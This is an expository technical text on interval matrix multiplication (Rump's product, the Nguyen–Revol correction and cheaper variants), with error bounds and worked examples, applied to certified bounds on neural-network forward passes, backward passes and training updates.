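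Mathematicians who prove theorems by computer have the same difficulty with larger matrices. *Numerical Computations and Computer Assisted Proofs of Periodic Orbits* (2016) involves interval matrices of roughly 5,000 × 5,000. The naive method would multiply about 125 billion pairs of intervals to compute a single product of two such matrices. The paper calls this method "very inefficient" and uses Rump's product instead.

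### Rump's product

Write A as mA + dA, where mA is the midpoint matrix and dA is an unknown deviation with |dA| ≤ rA in every entry. Write B as mB + dB in the same way, with |dB| ≤ rB. Then

AB = (mA + dA)(mB + dB) = mA·mB + mA·dB + dA·(mB + dB).

The term mA·mB contains nothing uncertain, so it can serve as the midpoint of the result. The radius then has to cover the other two terms. For any two matrices X and Y, |XY| ≤ |X|·|Y| holds in every entry, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Therefore

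|AB − mA·mB| ≤ |mA|·|dB| + |dA|·(|mB| + |dB|) ≤ |mA|·rB + rA·(|mB| + rB).

The last step replaces |dA| and |dB| with the larger matrices rA and rB, which cannot lower the total because nothing in it is negative. This proves that the interval matrix with

midpoint mC = mA·mB and radius rC = |mA|·rB + rA·(|mB| + rB)

contains AB for every permitted A and B. It is Rump's product.

In the radius, the term |mA|·rB is the effect of the uncertainty in B when A is at its midpoint. The other term, rA·(|mB| + rB), is the most that the uncertainty in A can add, since |mB| + rB is the largest absolute value that each entry of B can take. The absolute value must apply to mB alone, because |mB + rB| gives too small a radius wherever mB is negative. For example, the true range of [0, 2]·[−3, −1] is [−6, 0]. The correct formula returns [−6, 2], but the version with |mB + rB| returns [−4, 0], which does not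 enclose the true range.

The formula takes three matrix products: mA·mB, |mA|·rB and rA·(|mB| + rB). Rump notes that textbooks often write the radius as |mA|·rB + rA·|mB| + rA·rB, which gives the same matrix but takes one more product. The formula avoids that product by adding |mB| and rB before multiplying by rA. In the layer above, this replaces a product of 200 million operations with about 100,000 additions. Nguyen groups the terms as (|mA| + rA)·rB + rA·|mB|, with the same saving. On a computer, a fourth product usually covers the rounding error in the midpoint. If A is exact, rA = 0 and the formula reduces to the two-product rule for known weights.

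No step of the formula depends on the sign of an entry or on whether an interval contains zero, so BLAS routines can do all the computationally intensive work.

### Where the extra width comes from

As with single intervals, the loss comes from dependency. Multiplying out the brackets makes dB appear twice, and it can take a different value in each place in the formula. Multiplying out brackets in interval arithmetic can widen the result but never narrow it. Nguyen uses this rule to derive Rump's product as a sum of four smaller products that encloses the original product.

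For a single pair of intervals a = m_a ± r_a and b = m_b ± r_b, Rump's product is the midpoint-radius formula of the previous section. Its radius is p + q + s, where p = r_a·|m_b|, q = |m_a|·r_b and s = r_a·r_b. This is at most 1.5 times the exact radius. Rump proved this bound by considering the possible signs of the endpoints, and the proof also shows how the overestimation depends on relative precision.

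We can assume that both midpoints and both radii are positive, because changing the sign of a factor only changes the sign of the product, and the formula is exact when a midpoint or radius is zero. The upper end of the true product is then (m_a + r_a)(m_b + r_b), and the lower end depends on which of the two intervals contain zero. Let e and f be the relative precisions of a and b.

- **Neither interval has zero in its interior.** The lower end is (m_a − r_a)(m_b − r_b), so the true radius is p + q and the factor is 1 + s/(p + q). Since r_a = e·m_a and r_b = f·m_b, this equals 1 + ef/(e + f).
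- **Only b has zero in its interior.** The lower end is (m_a + r_a)(m_b − r_b), so the true radius is q + s and the factor is 1 + p/(q + s). Here m_b is smaller than r_b, so the factor is less than 1 + e/(1 + e). This is the same formula with f = 1, the value that the definition assigns to an interval containing zero.
- **Both intervals have zero in their interior.** The lower end is the smaller of (m_a + r_a)(m_b − r_b) and (m_a − r_a)(m_b + r_b), so the true radius is s plus the larger of p and q. The excess is the smaller of p and q, which exceeds neither the larger one nor s. The factor is therefore at most 1.5, which is the formula with e = f = 1.

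The remaining case, in which only a has zero in its interior, follows by swapping the factors. The bound 1 + ef/(e + f) therefore holds in every case. It grows with both e and f and reaches its maximum of 1.5 when both equal 1. The intervals 1 ± e and 1 ± f attain this bound, so no smaller bound in terms of e and f is possible.

### From single numbers to matrices

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of n such scalar products, and the radius of a sum of intervals is the sum of their radii. The radius of the hull is therefore the sum of the n exact radii, and the radius of Rump's product is the sum of the n overestimated ones. The overestimation factor for the entry is an average of the factors for its terms, weighted by their exact radii, so if no term is overestimated by more than a factor ρ, the entry isn't either.

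The scalar bound therefore also holds for matrices of any size. If every entry of A has relative precision e or better and every entry of B has f or better, each entry of Rump's product has an overestimation factor of at most 1 + ef/(e + f), which never exceeds 1.5. This bound ignores rounding errors. Revol and Théveny (2013), in *Parallel Implementation of Interval Matrix Multiplication*, consider the omission acceptable in double precision as long as the radii of the inputs are larger than about 10^−12 times their midpoints.

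| Relative precision of A | Relative precision of B | Largest overestimation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | any | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.005 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The product [0, 2]·[0, 4] from the previous section has the worst factor, 1.5, and summing more terms does not change this. A row of 1,000 entries [0, 2] times a column of 1,000 entries [0, 4] gives [−4,000, 8,000] instead of [0, 8,000], so the factor is still 1.5.

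In a network, the precision of the weights matters most, because the inputs of a hidden layer often have relative precision 1. An unstable ReLU outputs an interval [0, u], which has relative precision 1 because it contains zero. Multiplying it by a weight interval that excludes zero and has relative precision e gives a factor of exactly 1 + e/(1 + e), so the loss at such units is about 1% when the weights are accurate to 1%. A fixed tolerance on every weight works less well, because it is large compared with the small weights. A tolerance of ±0.1 gives a weight of 2 a relative precision of 0.05, but it turns a weight of 0.05 into the interval [−0.05, 0.15], which contains zero and has relative precision 1.

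Rump measured the overestimation for single products in 2011, using 100 × 100 matrices whose midpoints came from a standard normal distribution. With a radius of 1 on every entry, about 70% of the intervals contained zero, and the median overestimation factor was 1.20, with a maximum of 1.26. With a radius of 0.01, the median was 1.006. The median was also low, at 1.005, with a radius of 100, because intervals that wide are almost centred on zero.

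A second set of matrices had entries of widely different sizes, all with the same relative precision. The factor was 1.5 at relative precision 1 and 1.005 at 0.01, exactly the theoretical limits. It reached these limits because every entry was a multiple of the same interval 1 ± e, which made every term attain the bound, and not because the entries differed in size.

### The running example with uncertain weights

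In the second version of the running example, every weight can vary by ±0.1. The quantities for its first layer are

- mA with rows (1, −2) and (3, 1), and rA with 0.1 in every position;
- mB = (0.5, 0) and rB = (0.5, 1).

The three products are

- mA·mB = (0.5, 1.5),
- |mA|·rB = (0.5 + 2, 1.5 + 1) = (2.5, 2.5), and
- rA·(|mB| + rB) = rA·(1, 1) = (0.2, 0.2).

Both radii are 2.7, so Rump's product gives z1 = 0.5 ± 2.7 and z2 = 1.5 ± 2.7. The four-product rule gives the hull, which is [0, 1.1] + [−2.1, 2.1] for z1 and [0, 3.1] + [−1.1, 1.1] for z2.

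| Output | Exact weights | Hull with weights ±0.1 | Rump's product | Overestimation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | [−2, 3] | [−2.1, 3.2] | [−2.2, 3.2] | 1.019 |
| z2 | [−1, 4] | [−1.1, 4.2] | [−1.2, 4.2] | 1.019 |

The hull's bounds are all reachable. For example, z1 equals 3.2 at the input (1, −1) with weights 1.1 and −2.1. It equals −2.1 at (0, 1) when the second weight is −2.1, but no permitted combination gives −2.2.

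Only the lower bounds are too loose, and this follows from the scalar formulas. When the midpoints of a pair have the same sign, the upper end of the term in Rump's product is exact and the lower end is too low by 2·min(p, q, s). When the signs differ, the error is at the upper end. In this layer, the terms with x2 are exact because x2 has midpoint zero. The terms with x1 have positive midpoints and min(p, q, s) = 0.05, which lowers each lower bound by 0.1.

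The general bound for z1 is 1.091, because its least precise weight has relative precision 0.1 and the inputs contain zero. The term with x1 reaches that bound, but it adds a radius of only 0.55 to the hull, while the exact term with x2 adds 2.1, so the average is close to 1.

### Does the loss compound?

A factor of 1.5 per product would make the bounds too wide to be useful after many products if it compounded at every step. In 1999 Rump tested whether this happens in several calculations with many successive operations. For each formula, he divided the radius from midpoint-radius arithmetic by the radius from lower-upper arithmetic. These ratios measure only the widening caused by the midpoint-radius form. They leave out any dependency that affects both forms, so they are not overestimation factors relative to the hull.

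Most of the ratios were close to 1. For systems of linear equations with up to 500 unknowns and narrow intervals, the average ratio lay between 0.92 and 1.00. The ratio could fall below 1 because rounding sometimes widened the lower-upper result more than the midpoint-radius result. It never exceeded 1.10 for Brown's almost linear function and peaked at 1.21 for Griewank's function, both of which are standard test functions. A search for all the zeros of a two-variable system needed 19.7% more subdivisions in midpoint-radius form, while a four-variable system needed no extra subdivisions.

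Rump designed the hardest test to make the factor accumulate. It evaluates a sum of n products, each of n − 1 differences X − x_j, where X is an interval of radius e and the x_j are random numbers between −10 and 10.

| n | e = 10 | e = 1 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.01 | e = 10^−12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.59 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
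| 100 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.82 | 1.22 | 1.00 |

The worst average ratio was 1.82, for products of 99 factors. Losing a factor of 1.5 at each of the 98 multiplications would have given a ratio of about 10^17. Rump concluded that the factor "does not perpetuate", but in exact arithmetic the ratio in this test could not have exceeded 2. When one multiplies a chain of single intervals, the true range contains both the computed midpoint, which is the product of the midpoints, and the end of the computed interval farther from zero. The computed radius is the distance between these two points, so it is at most the full width of the true range, or twice the true radius. Adding up n such products cannot raise the ratio further.

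The overestimation has no such ceiling in a network, because terms of opposite sign can cancel in the midpoint and ReLU then cuts the interval at zero. Take a layer with an even number n of inputs, all in [0, u], and let half the weights of each unit lie in [0, 2] and the other half in [−2, 0]. The hull of each unit's sum is [−nu, nu], but Rump's product gives [−1.5nu, 1.5nu]. After ReLU these become [0, nu] and [0, 1.5nu]. The next layer's inputs have the same form, so similar weights add another factor of 1.5. After ten layers the intervals are 58 times as wide as those from lower-upper arithmetic. If the weights are instead 1 and −1, each accurate to 1%, the extra width is about 1% per layer and 10% over ten layers.

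## Choosing a tighter or a cheaper product

A tighter product is worthwhile when the overestimation factor is 1.5 per layer, which ruins the bounds of a ten-layer network, but hardly worth the extra work when the factor is 1.005. Several alternatives to Rump's product therefore trade width against computation. A correction by Hong Diep Nguyen and Nathalie Revol uses two more matrix products to lower the worst-case factor to about 1.17. If one of the matrices has no negative entries, as after a ReLU, four matrix products give the hull itself. Looser bounds on the radius reduce the computation to a single matrix product.

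Each method has two counts of matrix products, one for exact arithmetic and one with rounding control, meaning any measure that keeps the bounds valid despite rounding errors. Rump's method needs three products in exact arithmetic and four with rounding control, because the program then computes the midpoint product twice, once rounding down and once rounding up.

### The Nguyen–Revol correction

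The exact formula for a single pair of intervals corrects the midpoint and the radius by min(p, q, s), where p = r_a·|m_b|, q = |m_a|·r_b and s = r_a·r_b. A matrix routine can't compute this minimum, so Nguyen and Revol replace it with

t = min(|m_a|, r_a)·min(|m_b|, r_b).

Multiplying out t gives the smallest of the four numbers p, q, s and |m_a·m_b|, so t never exceeds min(p, q, s). Since t is also the product of a number that depends only on a and a number that depends only on b, a matrix multiplication routine can sum these terms.

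For matrices, let ρA contain the smaller of |mA| and rA in each position, with the sign of mA, and define ρB in the same way. The Nguyen–Revol product is

mC = mA·mB + ρA·ρB and

rC = |mA|·rB + rA·(|mB| + rB) − |ρA|·|ρB|.

The adjustment is sound. For a single pair with positive midpoints, moving the midpoint up by t and shortening the radius by t keeps the upper end of Rump's interval in place and raises the lower end by 2t. The true lower end is 2·min(p, q, s) above Rump's, so the raised end cannot pass it. Other signs mirror this case.

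The formula contains five matrix products. With directed rounding it takes seven, because mA·mB and ρA·ρB each have to be rounded both up and down. Rump credits the correction to a 2010 conference talk by Nguyen and Revol. Later papers cite Nguyen's doctoral thesis, *Efficient algorithms for verified scientific computing* (2011), for it.

The result is exact whenever at least one interval in each pair has no zero in its interior. If that interval is a, then |m_a| ≥ r_a, so |m_a·m_b| is at least p and t equals min(p, q, s). Width is lost only when both intervals straddle zero. Write α = |m_a|/r_a and β = |m_b|/r_b, and suppose that α ≤ β < 1. Divided by r_a·r_b, the true radius is 1 + β and the computed one is 1 + α + β − αβ, so the overestimation factor is

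1 + α(1 − β)/(1 + β).

This has a maximum of 4 − 2√2, or about 1.172, when α = β = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Papers usually round the maximum up to 1.18. As with Rump's product, the limit does not depend on the size of the matrices.

The product [−2, 5]·[−2, 5] comes close to the worst case. If the two factors vary independently, the true range is [−10, 25]. Rump's product returns [−20.5, 25], which is 1.3 times as wide as the true range, and the Nguyen–Revol product returns [−16, 25], which is 1.171 times as wide.

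In the running example with weights uncertain by ±0.1, Rump's product made both lower bounds too low by 0.1. ρA has rows (0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), and ρB = (0.5, 0), so ρA·ρB and |ρA|·|ρB| are both (0.05, 0.05). The midpoints become 0.55 and 1.55, and both radii fall from 2.7 to 2.65. The resulting bounds, z1 in [−2.1, 3.2] and z2 in [−1.1, 4.2], are the hull. This tightness was guaranteed because no weight interval in the example contains zero.

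### An earlier method with nine products

Nguyen had reached the same worst-case factor in 2010 by splitting one of the two interval matrices, A. Each entry of A that straddles zero is written as the sum of an interval centred on zero and an interval that does not cross zero. For example, [−2, 5] becomes [−2, 2] + [0, 3]. Multiplying the zero-centred part by B takes one matrix product, because ±rA times B is ±rA·(|mB| + rB). Multiplying the other part by B takes eight products. The total of nine includes those needed for directed rounding.

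For [−2, 5]·[−2, 5], the two parts give [−10, 10] and [−6, 15], which add up to [−16, 25]. The Nguyen–Revol product gave the same interval, and in exact arithmetic the two methods always agree. If both intervals straddle zero and reach further up than down, each method returns the upper end a^U·b^U and the lower end

a^L·b^U + a^U·b^L + a^L·b^L.

The case where an interval extends further below zero than above it follows by symmetry. If either interval does not contain zero in its interior, both methods are exact. The nine-product method is therefore no tighter than the seven-product one. Its remaining advantage is that it works directly on lower and upper bounds, without converting them to midpoints and radii.

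### The hull in four products when one factor is non-negative

ReLU and sigmoid outputs are never negative, and neither are raw pixel values. Let a layer's weights lie in [W^L, W^U] and its inputs in [X^L, X^U], with X^L ≥ 0. The minimum of each product w·x is then w^L·x^L if w^L is positive and w^L·x^U if it is negative. The maximum is w^U·x^U if w^U is positive and w^U·x^L if it is negative.

These choices depend only on the sign of a weight bound, so splitting the two weight matrices by sign makes them for all entries at once. With ⁺ for the positive entries of a matrix and ⁻ for the negative ones, the bounds are

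lower = (W^L)⁺·X^L + (W^L)⁻·X^U and

upper = (W^U)⁺·X^U + (W^U)⁻·X^L.

The result is the hull because each term in a sum reaches its own minimum or maximum, and no two terms in the same sum share an entry. Rounding control requires no products beyond these four, because the program rounds the two for the lower bound down and the two for the upper bound up. If the weights are also non-negative, both ⁻ matrices are zero and two products are enough.

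Nguyen's 2010 preprint gives the same rule with the non-negative matrix A on the left, but its final formula for the lower bound misprints A^U as A^L in the term with negative entries, so both terms use A^L. For [1, 2]·[−3, 1], the misprinted formula gives a lower bound of −3, but the true minimum is −6.

In the ten-layer network at the end of the previous section, Rump's product made the intervals 58 times as wide as lower-upper arithmetic did. The four-product rule removes this factor because it gives the hull of each layer's product. The Nguyen–Revol product would remove it too, but with more computation.

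### Computing the midpoint only once

Rump's 2012 paper also saves products. It computes the midpoint once, rounding to nearest, and widens the radius by a bound on the rounding error. For Rump's own product this gives a three-product version with midpoint mA·mB and radius

|mA|·(rB + (n + 2)·u·|mB|) + rA·(|mB| + rB),

where n is the number of columns of A and u is the unit roundoff. A tiny constant covers numbers too small for the normal floating-point range. The error term needs no matrix product of its own, because the program adds it to rB before multiplying by |mA|.

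How much wider the faster product makes the result depends on the width of the input intervals. *Interval Matrix Multiplication Using Fast Low-precision Arithmetic on GPU* (Ozaki, Ogita and Mukunoki) compares the two ways of handling the midpoint on 7,000 × 7,000 matrices. The midpoints were drawn from a normal distribution, and each radius was a random fraction, up to a limit c, of the size of its midpoint. The table shows the average radius of the result.

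| Limit c | Midpoint computed twice | Midpoint computed once |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−15 | 8.68 × 10^−12 | 3.47 × 10^−9 |
| 10^−12 | 4.45 × 10^−9 | 7.92 × 10^−9 |
| 10^−9 | 4.45 × 10^−6 | 4.46 × 10^−6 |
| 10^−6 | 4.45 × 10^−3 | 4.45 × 10^−3 |

With 64-bit midpoints, computing the midpoint once widens the narrowest intervals 400-fold and has no visible effect on the widest. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 500 million times larger, so by the same formula the radius would roughly double at c = 4 × 10^−4 and grow by about 4% at c = 0.01. The 4% increase is small but not negligible for a network with many layers.

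The same idea reduces the Nguyen–Revol product from seven products to five. Rump first rewrites its radius as

(|mA| + rA)·(|mB| + rB) − (|mA|·|mB| + |ρA|·|ρB|).

The bracket that this formula subtracts also measures the possible rounding error in the midpoint. One drawback is that when the intervals are narrow, the two large terms are nearly equal, so their difference is mostly rounding error. Another, which Revol and Théveny point out, is that the error bound assumes a fixed order of summation, which ordinary matrix libraries don't guarantee.

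### Cheaper radii

A radius may be slightly too large without harm, so it needs far less precision than a midpoint. A program can round |mA|, rA, |mB| and rB up to a shorter number format and multiply them in that format, also rounding up. Rump's product then takes two full-precision products and two low-precision ones, or one full-precision and two low-precision if it computes the midpoint only once. Ozaki, Ogita and colleagues found this about 30% faster, with a negligible loss of tightness, in *Accelerating interval matrix multiplication by mixed precision arithmetic* (2015). If a low-precision product takes half as long as a full-precision one, the four products take as long as three full-precision ones, which fits that figure.

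In their work on GPUs, Ozaki, Ogita and Mukunoki also replace the full-precision midpoint product. Their method splits each midpoint matrix into up to k pieces, chosen so that 32-bit arithmetic multiplies most pairs of pieces without rounding error, and takes k(k − 1)/2 + 2 low-precision products in total. For c = 10^−6, the average radius was 0.586 with k = 2, 0.0264 with k = 3 and 0.00446 with k = 5, compared with 0.00445 in the reference calculation. Using k = 5 takes twelve products, but fewer are enough for wider intervals. If the reference radius keeps growing in proportion to c, it would be about 45 at c = 0.01. The 0.58 that k = 2 adds, with three products, would then be about 1% of the reference radius.

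The fastest methods bound the radius without computing a matrix product. Let X and Y be non-negative matrices, such as |mA| and rB. Entry (i, j) of XY is the sum of X_ik·Y_kj over k. Replacing each X_ik with the largest entry in column k of X never lowers this sum, and neither does replacing each Y_kj with the largest entry in row k of Y. Each replacement turns the matrix product into a matrix-vector product, and the smaller of the two results is still an upper bound on the entry. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a batch of 100 examples, computing both bounds takes about 2 million operations instead of 200 million.

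Bounding both radius terms this way leaves only the midpoint product. This method, due to Ogita and Oishi, needs one matrix product in exact arithmetic and two with directed rounding. *Fast algorithms for floating-point interval matrix multiplication* (Ozaki, Ogita and colleagues, 2012) reduced those two to one by using an error bound for the midpoint.

In the running example, the weight midpoints have absolute values with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), so the column maxima are (3, 2). Suppose a batch contains two inputs with radii (0.5, 1) and (0.1, 0.2). The true product |mA|·rB gives a radius of 2.5 for both outputs of the first input and 0.5 for both outputs of the second. Using the row maxima of rB instead gives 2.5 for every output of both inputs, and using the column maxima of |mA| gives 3.5 for the first input and 0.7 for the second. Taking the smaller bound is exact for the first input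 but 40% too wide for the second.

No fixed factor limits this loss. If |mA| and rB are both the identity matrix, their product has zeros off the diagonal, but the bound is 1 in every position. But nothing is lost compared with Rump's product if all entries of rA are equal and all entries of rB are equal. A layer with the same tolerance on every weight and the same ε on every input meets this condition. Later layers generally don't, because their input radii differ from unit to unit and from example to example.

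### The options side by side

The factors in the table leave out rounding errors. "Low" stands for a matrix product in a shorter number format.

| Method | Products, exact arithmetic | Products, with rounding control | Largest overestimation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor known exactly | 2 | 3, or 2 with an error bound | 1 |
| One factor centred on zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One factor non-negative | 4 | 4 | 1 |
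| Nguyen's split | 9 | 9 | 1.17 |
| Nguyen–Revol product | 5 | 7, or 5 with an error bound | 1.17 |
| Rump's product | 3 | 4, or 3 with an error bound | 1.5 |
| Rump's product, low-precision radii | 1 + 2 low | 2 + 2 low, or 1 + 2 low with an error bound | just above 1.5 |
| Rump's product, row and column maxima | 1 | 2, or 1 with an error bound | no fixed limit |

### How much the correction gains in practice

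Rump's 2012 test on random 100 × 100 matrices, described in the previous section, also covered the Nguyen–Revol product. The table gives the median overestimation relative to the best possible floating-point result.

| Radius | Rump's product (4) | Nguyen–Revol (7) | Nguyen–Revol with error bound (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| 10 | 1.042 | 1.036 | 1.036 |
| 1 | 1.201 | 1.019 | 1.019 |
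| 0.01 | 1.006 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10^−10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10^−14 | 1.023 | 1.023 | 1.655 |
| 10^−15 | 1.213 | 1.216 | 6.977 |

The correction makes a large difference only at radius 1, where the radii are about as large as the midpoints. For much narrower or much wider intervals, Rump's product is already almost exact. In the last two rows, the width comes from rounding, and the slow exact method is no tighter than Rump's product. Rounding widens the five-product version the most, because of the subtraction in its radius.

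The contrast is sharper for Rump's second set of matrices, whose entries are all multiples of one interval. With the interval 1 ± 1, the Nguyen–Revol product lowered the median factor from 1.5 to 1.000, because zero is an endpoint of each entry. With 1 ± 10, it lowered the median factor only from 1.091 to 1.082. The formula above also gives 1.082 when α = β = 0.1.

Rump also tested the competing products inside an algorithm that encloses the inverse of an interval matrix. For relative radii between 10^−12 and 10^−4, all gave the same widths to four decimal places, and Rump concluded that the choice makes little practical difference. That conclusion does not apply to neural networks, because their hidden layers routinely produce intervals as wide as their midpoints.

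### A rule of choice

Nguyen and colleagues advise choosing a product based on how wide the input intervals are and how much overestimation and slowdown are acceptable. In a neural network, one should check the signs first, because they often make the hull fast enough to compute. The choice can differ from layer to layer.

If the weights are exact, the two-product rule gives the hull, so there is no choice to make. If the weights are uncertain and the layer's inputs are non-negative, the four-product rule gives the hull with the same number of products as Rump's method with directed rounding, so Rump's looser bounds save no products. Without rounding control, as is common in certified training, Rump's formula needs three products instead of four. It widens the bounds by less than 1% if every weight is accurate to 1%, but by up to 50% if the tolerance is as large as the weights.

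That leaves products in which both factors can take either sign. Examples are a layer after tanh, a first layer whose inputs are centred on zero, and the backward-pass step that multiplies a gradient by the transpose of uncertain weights. If the factors have relative precisions e and f, Rump's product exceeds the hull by a fraction of at most ef/(e + f), which is less than either e or f. Rump's product is therefore a good choice if at least one factor is known to within 1%. If both factors are about as wide as their midpoints, the Nguyen–Revol product is worth the extra computation.

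When three or four full products would take too long, computing the radii in low precision is the safest way to save time, provided that the hardware is faster in the shorter format. Row and column maxima suit layers with nearly uniform radii. Knowing which part of the radius is larger also helps, and the 2012 paper by Ozaki and colleagues includes a hybrid method that predicts this and picks an algorithm accordingly. For example, if the weights are accurate to 1% and every input is an interval [0, u], the term rA·(|mB| + rB) is at most 2% of |mA|·rB. A program can then compute |mA|·rB in full and bound the smaller term using maxima. Even if that bound is twice the term's true value, it adds only about 2% to the radius.

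## Bounding a forward pass, a backward pass and a training step

The calculation that bounds a complete training step follows ordinary training line by line, bounding the network's output, then the gradient of the loss, then the gradients inside the network, and finally the updated weights. Bounding only the output requires just the forward pass. Bounding how the output changes with each input also requires a backward pass, but no weight gradients.

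### The procedure line by line

Let the network have K layers and input a_0. In layer k, z_k is the result before the activation function σ, and a_k is the result after it. The last layer has no activation, so z_K is the output. G_k is the gradient of the loss with respect to z_k, and H_k is the gradient with respect to a_k. In the interval version, these vectors become interval vectors, and each weight matrix W_k becomes an interval matrix.

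| Line | Ordinary formula | Interval operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Layer | z_k = W_k·a_(k−1) + b_k | matrix product, addition |
| 2. Activation | a_k = σ(z_k) | σ at both bounds, if σ is increasing |
| 3. Loss gradient (squared error) | G_K = 2(z_K − y) | subtraction, scaling |
| 4. Weight gradient | G_k·a_(k−1)ᵀ | matrix product with one term per entry |
| 5. Bias gradient | G_k | none |
| 6. Gradient for the layer before | H_(k−1) = W_kᵀ·G_k | matrix product |
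| 7. Slope | G_(k−1) = σ′(z_(k−1)) ∘ H_(k−1) | element-wise product |
| 8. Batch average Δ | mean of the gradients | addition and scaling, or a special rule |
| 9. Update | θ − αΔ | scaling, subtraction |

Lines 1 and 2 run from the first layer to the last, and lines 4 to 7 run from the last layer back to the first. The program must store the intervals for every z_k and a_k because lines 4 and 7 reuse them.

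Line 7 needs care with activation functions other than ReLU. The ReLU slope never falls as z grows, so its values at the two ends of the interval bound it. The slope of tanh rises until z = 0 and then falls. Over [−1, 1] it is about 0.42 at both ends but 1 at z = 0, so a program that checks only the ends gets an interval that leaves out most of the true slopes.

For one training example, line 4 multiplies a column by a row, so each entry of the result is a single product and the element-wise rules give the hull directly. After a ReLU, a_(k−1) is never negative, so this takes two multiplications per entry.

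For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, and line 3 becomes G_K = p − y. Here y has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere, and p contains the probabilities that the softmax function computes from the output scores s:

p_i = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(s_j − s_i)), with the sum over all j other than i.

A class's probability rises with its own score and falls with every other score. Sosnin and colleagues therefore compute the lower bound of p_i from the lower bound of s_i and the upper bounds of the other scores, and the upper bound of p_i from the opposite bounds. Both bounds are exact for a box of scores. If p_i lies in [0.6, 0.8] and i is the true class, the gradient entry p_i − y_i lies in [−0.4, −0.2]. If somebody may have changed the label, y_i becomes [0, 1], and the entry widens to [−0.4, 0.8]. The class probabilities add up to 1, but bounding each one separately loses this constraint.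 Sosnin and colleagues found the interval bounds loose for cross-entropy with several classes, which led to weaker guarantees than for regression or for two classes.

### Which products have two uncertain factors

The two-product rule for a known matrix is exact. Where it applies depends on what is uncertain at the start.

| Uncertain at the start | Forward, W·a | Backward, Wᵀ·G | Weight gradient, G·aᵀ |
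|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | one uncertain factor | one uncertain factor | two uncertain factors |
| Weights only | two, except in the first layer | two | two, except in the first layer |
| Inputs and weights | two | two | two |

Even with known weights, the backward pass multiplies two uncertain factors at each activation, the activation's slope and the incoming gradient, because both depend on the input.

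When the weights are uncertain, the previous section's rule for choosing a product applies. In a ReLU network, this means using the four-product rule for the forward pass from the second layer on, and either Rump's product or the Nguyen–Revol product for the backward pass.

### The running example, from input to output

In the second version of the running example, every weight can vary by ±0.1. The hull of the first layer was z1 in [−2.1, 3.2] and z2 in [−1.1, 4.2], and Rump's product made both lower bounds 0.1 too low. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so both methods pass the same intervals, [0, 3.2] and [0, 4.2], to the output layer.

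The output weights lie in [0.9, 1.1] and [−1.1, −0.9]. The hull product gives

[0.9, 1.1]·[0, 3.2] + [−1.1, −0.9]·[0, 4.2] = [0, 3.52] + [−4.62, 0] = [−4.62, 3.52].

For Rump's product, we write the hidden outputs as 1.6 ± 1.6 and 2.1 ± 2.1. The midpoint is 1.6 − 2.1 = −0.5, and the radius is 1.6 + 2.1 + 0.1·(3.2 + 4.2) = 4.44, which gives [−4.94, 3.94].

The true range is about [−4.62, 2.77]. The input (1, 1) reaches the lower end, because there the first unit is off and the second can reach 4.2. No input reaches the hull product's upper end of 3.52, which requires z1 = 3.2 and the second unit to be off. z1 can equal 3.2 only at the input (1, −1), where z2 is at least 2.9 − 1.1 = 1.8, so the second unit is on and lowers the output. The output reaches its true upper end at x2 = −1 and x1 of about 0.38. The hull product overestimates the true range by a factor of 1.10, and Rump's by a factor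 of 1.20.

### The running example, backwards

The backward pass bounds the derivatives of the output if it starts with 1 instead of the loss gradient. Line 6 then gives the output weights, [0.9, 1.1] and [−1.1, −0.9]. Both units are unstable, so both slopes are [0, 1], and line 7 gives [0, 1.1] and [−1.1, 0].

The last step multiplies by the transpose of W. For the derivative with respect to x2, the relevant weights lie in [−2.1, −1.9] and [0.9, 1.1]. The hull product gives

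[−2.1, −1.9]·[0, 1.1] + [0.9, 1.1]·[−1.1, 0] = [−2.31, 0] + [−1.21, 0] = [−3.52, 0].

In midpoint-radius form, the gradients are 0.55 ± 0.55 and −0.55 ± 0.55. Rump's product has midpoint −1.1 − 0.55 = −1.65 and radius 1.1 + 0.55 + 0.1·(1.1 + 1.1) = 1.87, so the resulting interval is [−3.52, 0.22].

| Quantity | True range | Hull product | Rump's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output y | [−4.62, 2.77] | [−4.62, 3.52] | [−4.94, 3.94] |
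| Derivative with respect to x1 | [−3.41, 1.21] | [−3.41, 1.21] | [−3.52, 1.32] |
| Derivative with respect to x2 | [−3.52, −0.81] | [−3.52, 0] | [−3.52, 0.22] |

The true ranges of the derivatives are the smallest intervals that contain every value at points where the derivative exists.

With the hull product, the calculation proves that raising x2 never raises the output for any permitted weights. Rump's product does not determine the sign of this effect, although its radius is only 6% larger. The Nguyen–Revol product would also give the hull here, as it did in the first layer.

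Even the hull product's upper bound of 0 is loose. The derivative could reach 0 only if both units were off, but at least one is on at every input except (0, 0), so the derivative is at most −0.81 everywhere else. Line 7 bounds the two slopes separately, so it does not exclude the case where both units are off.

### One weight update

Suppose the network trains on one example with target 0, squared error and α = 0.01. Take the first output weight, which starts in [0.9, 1.1], and let the input lie anywhere in the original box. With the hull product, the loss gradient is 2·[−4.62, 3.52] = [−9.24, 7.04]. Multiplying it by the first hidden output, [0, 3.2], gives a weight gradient of about [−29.6, 22.5]. The updated weight lies in

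[0.9 − 0.225, 1.1 + 0.296] = [0.675, 1.396].

A single step has made the interval 3.6 times as wide.

The bounds are much tighter if the training input is known exactly. At the input (1, 0), z1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and z2 in [2.9, 3.1], so both units are certainly on. The output lies in [−2.6, −1.4], the loss gradient in [−5.2, −2.8] and the weight gradient in [−5.72, −2.52]. The updated weight lies in [0.925, 1.157], which is 16% wider than the old weight's interval. Its true range is narrower, about [0.932, 1.148], because the gradient depends on the old weight and the subtraction in line 9 doesn't account for this.

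### Attention and gated units

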